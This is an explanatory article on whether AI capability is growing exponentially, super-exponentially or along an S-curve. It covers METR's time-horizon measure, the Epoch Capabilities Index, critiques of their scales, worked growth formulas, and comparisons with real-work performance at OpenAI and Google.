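# Exponential and super-exponential growth in AI progress, and the argument from long-run economic growth

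## Exponential, super-exponential and S-shaped growth

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by plotting models' test scores against release dates. Scores have risen quickly for years, and people disagree about how they will change from here. They could keep growing at a steady percentage rate, which is exponential growth. The percentage rate could itself rise, which is super-exponential growth. Or growth could slow until the scores level off, which produces an S-shaped curve.

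METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, fits an exponential trend to its measurements because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown so far (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves instead and projects a plateau in the near future. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, say growth could become super-exponential if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

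The shape of the growth curve matters more to a forecast than the current growth rate. Two forecasters who agree exactly on how long the last doubling took can still differ by a factor of several thousand in their forecasts for three years ahead if they assume different shapes.

### The three formulas

Write $x$ for the quantity that grows and $t$ for time. Exponential growth follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = gx$$

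where $g$ is a constant. The amount gained each month rises as $x$ rises, but the percentage gained stays the same. The solution is $x(t) = x_0 e^{gt}$, with $x_0$ the starting value. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$, or about $0.69/g$, however large $x$ has become. Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). On such an axis an exponential is a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth.

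Hyperbolic growth is the super-exponential form that comes up most in these debates. It raises the exponent on $x$ a little above 1:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

Divide both sides by $x$ and the difference is plain: the percentage growth rate is now $ax^{\varepsilon}$, which goes up whenever $x$ does. The solution is

$$x(t) = x_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{t^*}\right)^{-1/\varepsilon}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon a x_0^{\varepsilon}}$$

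As $t$ approaches $t^*$, the bracket shrinks to zero and $x$ goes to infinity. The date $t^*$ is the finite-time singularity. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends upwards until it is vertical.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula has to stop fitting before $t^*$. For example, Johansen and Sornette found in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that long-run population growth was compatible with a singularity around 2052, but the growth rate peaked in 1970, about 80 years earlier. Genewein and colleagues expect that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. So someone can expect both years of super-exponential growth and an eventual ceiling.

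Super-exponential growth need not involve a singularity. Suppose successive doublings took 4 months, then 2, then 4/3, then 1, with the nth doubling taking 4/n months. Growth would keep speeding up, but the total time for all the doublings would have no upper limit, so the quantity would be finite on every date.

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = gx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right), \qquad x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-g(t - t_m)}}$$

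Here $K$ is the ceiling and $t_m$ is the date of the midpoint. While $x$ is tiny compared with $K$, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, though too slightly to notice at first, and reaches half of $g$ when $x$ is at half the ceiling. This is the inflection point, where the monthly increases stop growing and start to shrink. On a logarithmic axis, the curve starts out nearly straight, then bends and flattens.

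### A worked example

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 hour and takes 4 months to double for the first time. If the doubling time stays constant, the quantity doubles ten times in 40 months and reaches $2^{10}$, or 1,024, hours.

Now make each doubling 10% shorter than the last: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24. However many of these one adds up, the total never passes $4/(1 - 0.9) = 4/0.1 = 40$ months. Infinitely many doublings fit into the same 40 months, so that is where the formula reaches infinity. (This is hyperbolic growth with $\varepsilon$ of about 0.15, because in the hyperbolic formula each doubling takes $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before.)

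In the S-shaped case, the quantity has a ceiling of 1,024 hours and the same early growth as the exponential. It therefore reaches exactly half that ceiling at month 40.

| Month | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 60 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million | 341 |
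| 40 | 1,024 | infinite | 512 |

At month 6 the columns are too close to tell apart. After a year the accelerating quantity is 30% ahead of the exponential, a gap that good measurements might barely detect. By month 36 the accelerating quantity reaches 3.8 million hours, or about 1,900 years of full-time work, which is probably a reason to start doubting the formula.

The S-curve is harder to spot. If $E$ is the value of the matching exponential, the logistic formula reduces to $x/E = 1 - x/K$, so the S-curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is 10%. In the example, the S-curve reaches that point after 27 months and almost seven doublings, when it is at 102 hours and the exponential is at 114. Less than 13 months later, the shortfall is 50%.

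It is therefore very hard to estimate a ceiling from early data. Raising the ceiling in the example tenfold, to 10,240 hours, changes the value at month 12 by less than 1%. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) attributes the difficulty to the form of the curve, because early data contain plenty of information about initial growth but almost none about later damping. METR cites the same problem as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its own data, since small differences in the early points can produce wildly different ceilings. A ceiling may still exist, since a good exponential fit to early data was to be expected with or without one.

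### Kinks and continuing acceleration

A line that gets steeper on a logarithmic chart can mean two things, which people often confuse. Growth may have stepped up once to a faster but constant rate, which produces a kink where two straight lines meet. Or the growth rate may be rising continually, in which case the line will keep getting steeper.

Suppose six doublings in a row took 8, 8, 8, 4, 4 and 4 months. A forecaster who sees a single switch to faster growth expects the seventh to take 4 months as well. A second forecaster fits a smooth trend to all six (a straight line through the logarithms of the doubling times) and finds that each doubling takes about 16% less time than the last. The second forecaster therefore expects the seventh to take 3 months and calculates a singularity within 19 months. The first forecaster, using the same data but a different curve, expects growth by a factor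 of about 25 over that period.

Only measurements taken after the speed-up can show whether it was a single kink or continuing acceleration, and with noisy data that takes several more doublings. Until then, the cause of the speed-up is a useful clue. A kink needs a one-off cause, such as a new training method or a jump in spending. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, attributes a recent speed-up to one such cause, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts a return to slower growth once the method takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Continuing acceleration needs a cause that gets stronger as the quantity grows, such as AI that speeds up AI research. A run of separate kinks, each with its own cause, could also look like smooth acceleration for a while, and the curve alone would not show the difference.

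### How METR measures a time horizon

The example above was in hours because METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is too. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

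METR gets these lengths by timing people. For most tasks it hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. Where METR has no reliable timing, it estimates the length, which is common for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

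Then the AI model tries the same tasks, typically eight times each, according to METR (2026). Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and where a task has a graded score METR sets the pass mark at human level. The results go into this formula:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When $t$ equals $h$ the logarithms cancel and $p$ is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how fast success drops off as tasks get longer.

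For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 1 (with natural logarithms), which simplifies the formula to $p = h/(h+t)$. On a four-hour task, roughly four times its 50% horizon, the model should succeed about one time in five.

This success curve is also logistic, but it describes one model on tasks of different lengths. Its shape has no bearing on the dispute over S-shaped progress, which is about how $h$ changes from one model to the next. METR studies that change by plotting the logarithm of $h$ against release dates. A straight line on that plot means the time horizon is growing exponentially.

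METR (2026) explains that a two-hour horizon refers to the human labour that an AI model can replace. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours, but models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

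Estimates for single models are rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, METR gives a horizon of 320 minutes with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, and the 10% gap between an S-curve and an exponential would be too small to detect with that much uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's figure because the errors are highly correlated. A batch of tasks that happens to be hard for AI lowers the estimate for every model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found that increasing human time by the same ratio does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. The newest measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026.

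### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI instead uses existing tests. A benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models, is useful only for a limited time, because models soon score close to 100% and can no longer be distinguished by their results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks (41 as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI).

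The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a capability $C$, and each benchmark gets a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score is $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, with the same $\sigma$ as in METR's formula, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. All these numbers are fitted together, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks. Each benchmark needs its own slope because some cover a much wider range of ability than others. A model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI does not use release dates or computing budgets in the fit, so the method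 does not assume any particular trend over time. It does assume that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) admit that this is false in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, but keep the assumption for simplicity.

The ECI's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other score. As with degrees Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so it makes no sense to ask how long the ECI takes to double. Ho and colleagues compared the scores with METR's time horizons. The scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, and a linear fit explained 85% of the variation. If that relation holds, steady gains in ECI points correspond to exponential growth in time horizons, and an ECI trend that bends upwards corresponds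 to super-exponential growth.

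## How the measure of AI capability changes the shape of the curve

The ECI and the time horizon produce very different curves for the same models. On linear axes, ECI scores rise in a nearly straight line, with a modest bend in 2024, while time horizons stay near the bottom of the chart for years and then rise steeply. The two plots are compatible because the measures are related logarithmically, so each plot is roughly the other with a rescaled vertical axis.

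Suppose three imaginary models have ECI scores of 130, 140 and 150 and time horizons of 15, 45 and 135 minutes. Each step adds 10 ECI points, but the first adds 30 minutes to the time horizon and the second adds 90. Whether progress sped up depends on which unit is closer to what people mean by capability.

### Scales with equal units

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which show that first beat second but not by how much. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also has equal units. A ratio scale, such as time in minutes, adds a true zero, so 20 minutes is twice as long as 10.

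To call a trend straight, accelerating or flattening, one has to compare gains made at different times, and that requires equal units. Exponential growth is more demanding still, because a constant percentage rate makes sense only with a true zero. (The nearest equivalent on an interval scale is that the yearly gains themselves grow by a constant percentage.)

On an ordinal scale, the shape of a curve means nothing at all. Suppose a capability score follows $c(t) = e^{gt}$, and only the order of the scores is meaningful. Any transformation that preserves the order is then just as good a score:

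- $\ln c = gt$ is a straight line.
- $e^{c}$ grows faster than any exponential.
- $c/(1+c)$ is a logistic S-curve.

All three rank every model identically. With a suitable transformation, any rising curve can become any other rising curve.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, so a doubling has a definite meaning. Treating the chart as a measure of AI capability in general is harder to justify.

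### Gregory Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no good y-axis. To get from a chart to what people care about, we have to infer the trait a test measures from the recorded results, and then infer capability in the ordinary sense from that trait. Rankings can carry over through both steps even if the relationships are loose. For example, whoever scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. But the sizes of the gaps between scores carry over only if the relationships are extremely close, and someone who gets six answers right out of ten is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four.

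Lewis applies this to each of the usual measures. Percentage scores on a benchmark have a floor and a ceiling, and a point gained may be worth more on one part of the scale than on another. For an autopilot, nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent, while for scientific breakthroughs even a low success rate would be valuable. Chess-style ratings rest on a true ratio scale, the odds of winning, but a program that never loses to a human has infinite odds without being infinitely better at chess.

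The ECI's equal units come from Epoch AI's assumption that a logistic curve relates capability to benchmark score. Lewis says other curves could fit about as well, though using one would change only the details. The bigger worry is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. If each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, real progress could slow while the ECI keeps rising in a straight line. The statistical fit can separate slowing progress from narrowing benchmarks only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve, except that it can be shifted and stretched for each one.

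For time horizons, Lewis proposes that the time people need rises exponentially with the difficulty of a task relative to their ability. In symbols,

$$T = k \cdot 10^{\,D - A}$$

where $T$ is the time taken, $D$ the difficulty, $A$ the person's ability and $k$ a constant. Every extra unit of difficulty then multiplies the time by ten. An AI that handles one more unit of difficulty each year would show exponential growth in its time horizon, although its ability rose in a straight line. Research on human test-takers gives the idea some support, since completion times tend to spread out in ratios (taking half as long is about as common as taking twice as long). METR's own data fit too: each extra 6% of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

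Lewis also points to an odd consequence of equating capability with minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about twelve. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

That example makes it hard to treat hours as units of intelligence. It is less convincing if capability means usefulness, because employers pay for labour by the hour, and a model that can take over a job twice as long may well be worth twice as much. Lewis also has not shown that ability rises in a straight line. The formula for $T$ depends on its own choice of units, and it shows only that the straight-line reading fits the data as well as the exponential one.

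Agreement between two measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Progress on both the ECI and the time horizon sped up in 2024, and Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain both. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while the longer ones need many steps in a row, which magnifies small differences between models. On a task with ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% lifts the overall success rate from 35% to 60%. A model family's progress will therefore seem to speed up as it moves from single-action tasks to multi-step ones. The ECI added many new reasoning benchmarks around the same time. Lewis doesn't regard this explanation as conclusive, and new training methods are an obvious alternative. But Epoch AI also warns that the speed-up may not be general, since it appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

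A trend can also break on one measure but not on another. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on one such case. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, departed from their earlier trend, while the ECI did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer outputs.

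If Lewis is right, exponential growth in the time horizon doesn't imply that AI is getting exponentially smarter. Models can still be ranked, and people can often tell a large gap from a small one. Forecasts in a measure's own units are also unaffected. A prediction that some model will complete half of all 40-hour tasks in METR's suite by a given month will turn out true or false, whatever capability is, and so will a prediction about unemployment or spending on AI. The dispute over exponential and super-exponential growth also remains meaningful for the time horizon in minutes, because we can check whether its doublings take less and less time.

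A task's length in minutes depends on who does it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. Systematic errors as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. However, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the factor changed with task length, which could happen if METR's stronger professionals took on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

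### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They began with a version of METR's formula in which all models share one slope:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

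Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the length of the task, $\alpha$ the ability of the model and $\beta$ the common slope. They then replaced $\log_2 t$ with $f(\log_2 t)$, where $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell, so longer tasks could not count as easier on average. A second version also let each task be harder or easier than the average for its length, and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

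Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility helped by splitting the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the formulas to four groups, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group in turn. Both new versions predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 scoring measures.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

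Suppose the curve is a fifth as steep in the flat stretch as elsewhere, and a developer's models gain ability at a constant rate. If their horizon takes a year to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, it would have taken only about ten weeks to grow from 3 minutes to 30. The horizon would grow quickly and then slow down, even though the models were improving at the same rate throughout.

The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4 (OpenAI's flagship model of 2023). Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new and original estimates are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the observed exponential growth, and their fits do not use release dates.

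They also found that, after rescaling, the ability scores $\alpha$ from their second version match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be tracking a general ability score, with labels in minutes that are somewhat inaccurate in the middle of the range. That fits well with Lewis's view. It doesn't settle how task length relates to difficulty above 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks, where the relation could flatten or steepen again.

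### The infinite-horizon argument

Some forecasters think that time horizons must eventually grow super-exponentially, even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. A model's time horizon is the length of task up to which it performs well enough.
2. An AI that matches human experts on tasks of every length performs well enough at any length, so its horizon is infinite.
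3. Such an AI will exist at some finite date.
4. A quantity that grows exponentially is finite on every date.

It follows that the horizon must leave its exponential path before the date in premise 3. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how long before that date the departure happens. The horizon could double steadily for many years and then jump suddenly.

Premise 2 depends on what "well enough" means. METR requires a fixed success rate, such as 50%, regardless of how well humans do. Human experts also fail more often as tasks get longer, and Lewis notes that the professionals METR hired have a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half on its tasks. An AI that exactly matched them would have the same finite horizon. Premise 2 is true only if the horizon is redefined as the task length at which the AI's success rate drops below the experts'.

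With that definition, the horizon can become infinite even if the AI improves at a constant rate. Suppose an AI beats experts by 10 percentage points on one-minute tasks, but its lead shrinks by 5 points each time the task gets ten times longer. The lead disappears after two tenfold steps, so the horizon is 100 minutes. If the loss per step then falls by one point a year, the horizon grows to 5 hours after one year, 36 hours after two, and 1,667 hours (most of a working year) after three. It passes 80,000 working years in the fourth year and becomes infinite in the fifth, when the loss per step reaches zero.

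In this example the curve is super-exponential because of how the measure is defined. It can still matter in practice, since the AI really would become competitive on year-long projects within a few years. But the definition doesn't make AI improve faster, so the curve gives no reason to expect better models to start arriving more quickly.

Someone who expects exponential growth to continue indefinitely could also object that premise 3 assumes the conclusion, because they already expect that AI will never match experts on tasks of unlimited length. Premise 3 would need independent support, such as a reason to think that a particular training method will produce an AI that matches them.

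The practical difference may be small, because no actual project is infinitely long. Even under plain exponential growth, a horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months reaches 80,000 hours, a full 40-year career, in about four years.

### How a failure rate produces each shape

A simple model of why long tasks are harder, associated with the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the possible causes easier to see. A long task is a chain of small steps, and the AI runs a constant risk of fatal error on each stretch of work. Write $\lambda$ for the failure rate per hour of human task length. The chance of getting through a task of length $t$ is

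$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}$$

At a failure rate of 0.10 per hour, the horizon is 6.9 hours. Halve the rate and the horizon doubles.

How the horizon grows now depends on how $\lambda$ falls. If it falls by a constant percentage, so that $\lambda = \lambda_0 e^{-gt}$ (with $t$ now standing for calendar time), the horizon is $(\ln 2/\lambda_0)\,e^{gt}$, an exponential. If it falls in a straight line to zero at date $t^*$, the horizon is

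$$h(t) = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_0}\left(1 - \frac{t}{t^*}\right)^{-1}$$

This is hyperbolic growth with $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Year | Failure rate per hour, halving yearly | Horizon | Failure rate per hour, falling by 0.02 yearly | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 6.9 hours | 0.10 | 6.9 hours |
| 1 | 0.050 | 13.9 | 0.08 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 27.7 | 0.06 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 55.5 | 0.04 | 17.3 |
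| 4 | 0.006 | 111 | 0.02 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 222 | 0 | infinite |

A year before the singularity, the horizon that goes to infinity is less than a third as long as the exponential one. In the same model, the horizon instead levels off at about 139 hours if ambiguous instructions or other unavoidable problems keep $\lambda$ from falling below 0.005 per hour.

Which of the three shapes the curve takes therefore depends on whether errors shrink by a constant proportion, fall to zero or reach a floor. A straight fall to zero seems the least likely, because the last errors in a complicated system are usually the hardest to remove. But if an AI gets better at noticing and repairing its own mistakes, its failures could fall faster than this suggests for a while, since only unrepaired mistakes count as failures.

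The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful, though. If failures were random, eight attempts at a task as long as the model's horizon would all have the same result less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same result in 83% of sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% under the straight-line formula with independent attempts. Many failures evidently occur because there are particular tasks that a model cannot do.

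*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a study of what such data can reveal, lists five possible sources of bias in estimates from repeated runs, including correlated attempts, the mix of tasks, and errors in the human times. It also cautions that results about the number of steps do not carry over directly to human working time, because a long task may not start the same way as a short one.

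### Jacob Hilton's doubts

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, offers a different model that fits the success curves about as well. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and the AI fails if that part is beyond it. Imagine that a task draws one random difficulty for each minute of its length, $t$ draws in all, while the AI draws $n$ random skill levels from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its best draw beats the task's hardest. Each of the $n + t$ draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is

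$$p = \frac{n}{n+t}$$

This same formula described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with $n$ as the horizon. It explains more naturally why a model keeps failing the same tasks. It has no failure rate that could drop to zero, so the horizon becomes infinite only if $n$ does.

Leaving aside AI that speeds up AI research, Hilton considers it unreasonable to give even 5% weight to a super-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. A forecaster from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, largely agreed that the measurements so far can't settle the question. The group expects super-exponential growth mainly for conceptual reasons. One is that "meta-skills" such as long-term planning might let an AI handle projects of any length, as they seem to do for people. If so, later doublings should take less extra computing power than earlier ones. Hilton doubts that such skills exist in the form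 this argument requires.

Another participant had thought the infinite-horizon argument was the best reason to expect super-exponential growth. They asked whether the AI Futures Project still relied on it, since the project's definition uses absolute success rates and might never yield an infinite horizon. Without that argument, the case for super-exponential growth depends mostly on meta-skills.

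The meta-skills idea has some plausibility because employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, and the trials work reasonably well. But AI models can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do, so success on short tasks seems to be a poorer guide to success on long ones for AI than for people. A better reply applies to work that people can break into pieces. If an AI could reliably do real week-long projects, many copies working in sequence might complete a year's worth of work. This might suit research inside AI companies well, because few projects there last much longer than a year.

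Nguyen and Fithian's spline offers a partial test of whether meta-skills make long tasks progressively easier to master. If they do, the curve relating task length to difficulty should flatten at the long end. The only flat stretch they found ends at 30 minutes, and the curve is close to straight above that. This is some evidence against meta-skills having this effect below 30 hours, though METR has timed people on very few of the longest tasks.

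### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but ordinary work often has neither. The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure how much difference this makes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using 80% horizons, the paper compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how AI performs on work inside OpenAI and Google.

Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon of the best models on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matched each company's data with the horizon expected for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend, so the gap was widening.

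Naam estimated the benchmark side of the comparison by converting ECI scores into horizons. Because the relation is exponential, a modest error in ECI points can make the estimate in hours wrong by a large factor. Naam lists this as one of three objections to the comparison. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company, but it could not explain the matched ratios.

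The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible, which could matter a lot at 80% reliability. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees hand to an AI can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the data don't exist. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the AI must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Under the simple formula $p = h/(h+t)$, the 80% horizon is then only a quarter as long as it would be if every task were possible, while the 50% horizon is 30% shorter. If a fifth or more of the tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect AI would have no meaningful 80% horizon.

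OpenAI's success rates suggest that the choice of reliability level matters. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs, fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), and complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. A 46% success rate at around three hours puts the 50% horizon at somewhat over two hours, more than ten times the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. On METR's tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was only four times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds for newer models on benchmarks, the matched gap at 50% reliability would be about 12-fold instead of 33-fold. This calculation is rough because the two sets of internal figures may cover different tasks.

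It also suggests that success depends less on task length in real work than in METR's tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of general computer use, points the same way. It found that 76% of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI agents, but so are 44% of the tasks that people find easy. It concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly. When length predicts difficulty poorly, the time horizon is a poor summary of what a model can do, and small changes in reliability can change it a lot.

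The companies' own accounts are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80% reliability, because an agent can succeed at some multi-day tasks and still fail many short ones. The company added that overall progress would probably be slower than its figures for code and experiments. A second OpenAI report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and subtitled "The jagged frontier", described agents' performance as uneven. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work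 were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

If the gap in Naam's ratios stayed constant, the real-work horizon would follow the same exponential as the benchmark horizon, only later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at four months each. Slower growth in the real-work horizon would matter more, because the gap would keep widening and the benchmark trend would be of little use for predicting when AI can do a given kind of work. But Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only June to October, about one doubling time on METR's trend, and a change in the tasks that employees delegate could produce it, since people who trust their agents more will give them harder work.

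### Tasks that need judgment

METR has started to test work that its time-horizon tasks leave out. Alongside new long tasks, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes some that need judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

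These abilities are improving too. On the design tasks, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Because the grades form an ordinal scale, they show that models improved but not how fast, and they fit a straight line as well as an exponential. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

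## Whether AI capability data favour exponential or faster growth

METR's published doubling time for the 50% time horizon fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. The two figures cover different years and different tasks, so the drop doesn't by itself show super-exponential growth. Most of it seems to reflect a single speed-up around 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The evidence that growth has kept accelerating since then is much weaker.

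### METR's doubling times

In the first estimate, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of models released between 2019 and early 2025 had doubled about every 7 months. The rate for 2023–2025 alone was within 11% of that. METR also tried fitting linear and hyperbolic growth in the horizon over the same period, but exponential growth fit much better than either. The 2025 paper mentioned that doublings since 2024 might be taking only 3 to 5 months, though according to *METR Time Horizons* this rested on just six data points.

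By August 2025 the hint of acceleration was stronger. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. These figures suggest steady acceleration, but eight months is a short time to measure a trend. If the true doubling time were still 210 days, one reading about 55% too high at the end of the period could produce an apparent 135. Errors of that size are ordinary. Five months later, METR revised its figure for GPT-5 by 55%, though upwards.

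That revision came with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, for which METR re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date:

| Estimate published | Models released | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 228, but the old set for models before 2023 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
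| January 2026 | 2023 to late 2025 | 228 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | 2024 to late 2025 | 228 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | public models up to late 2026 | a new set with much longer tasks | 3.6 months |

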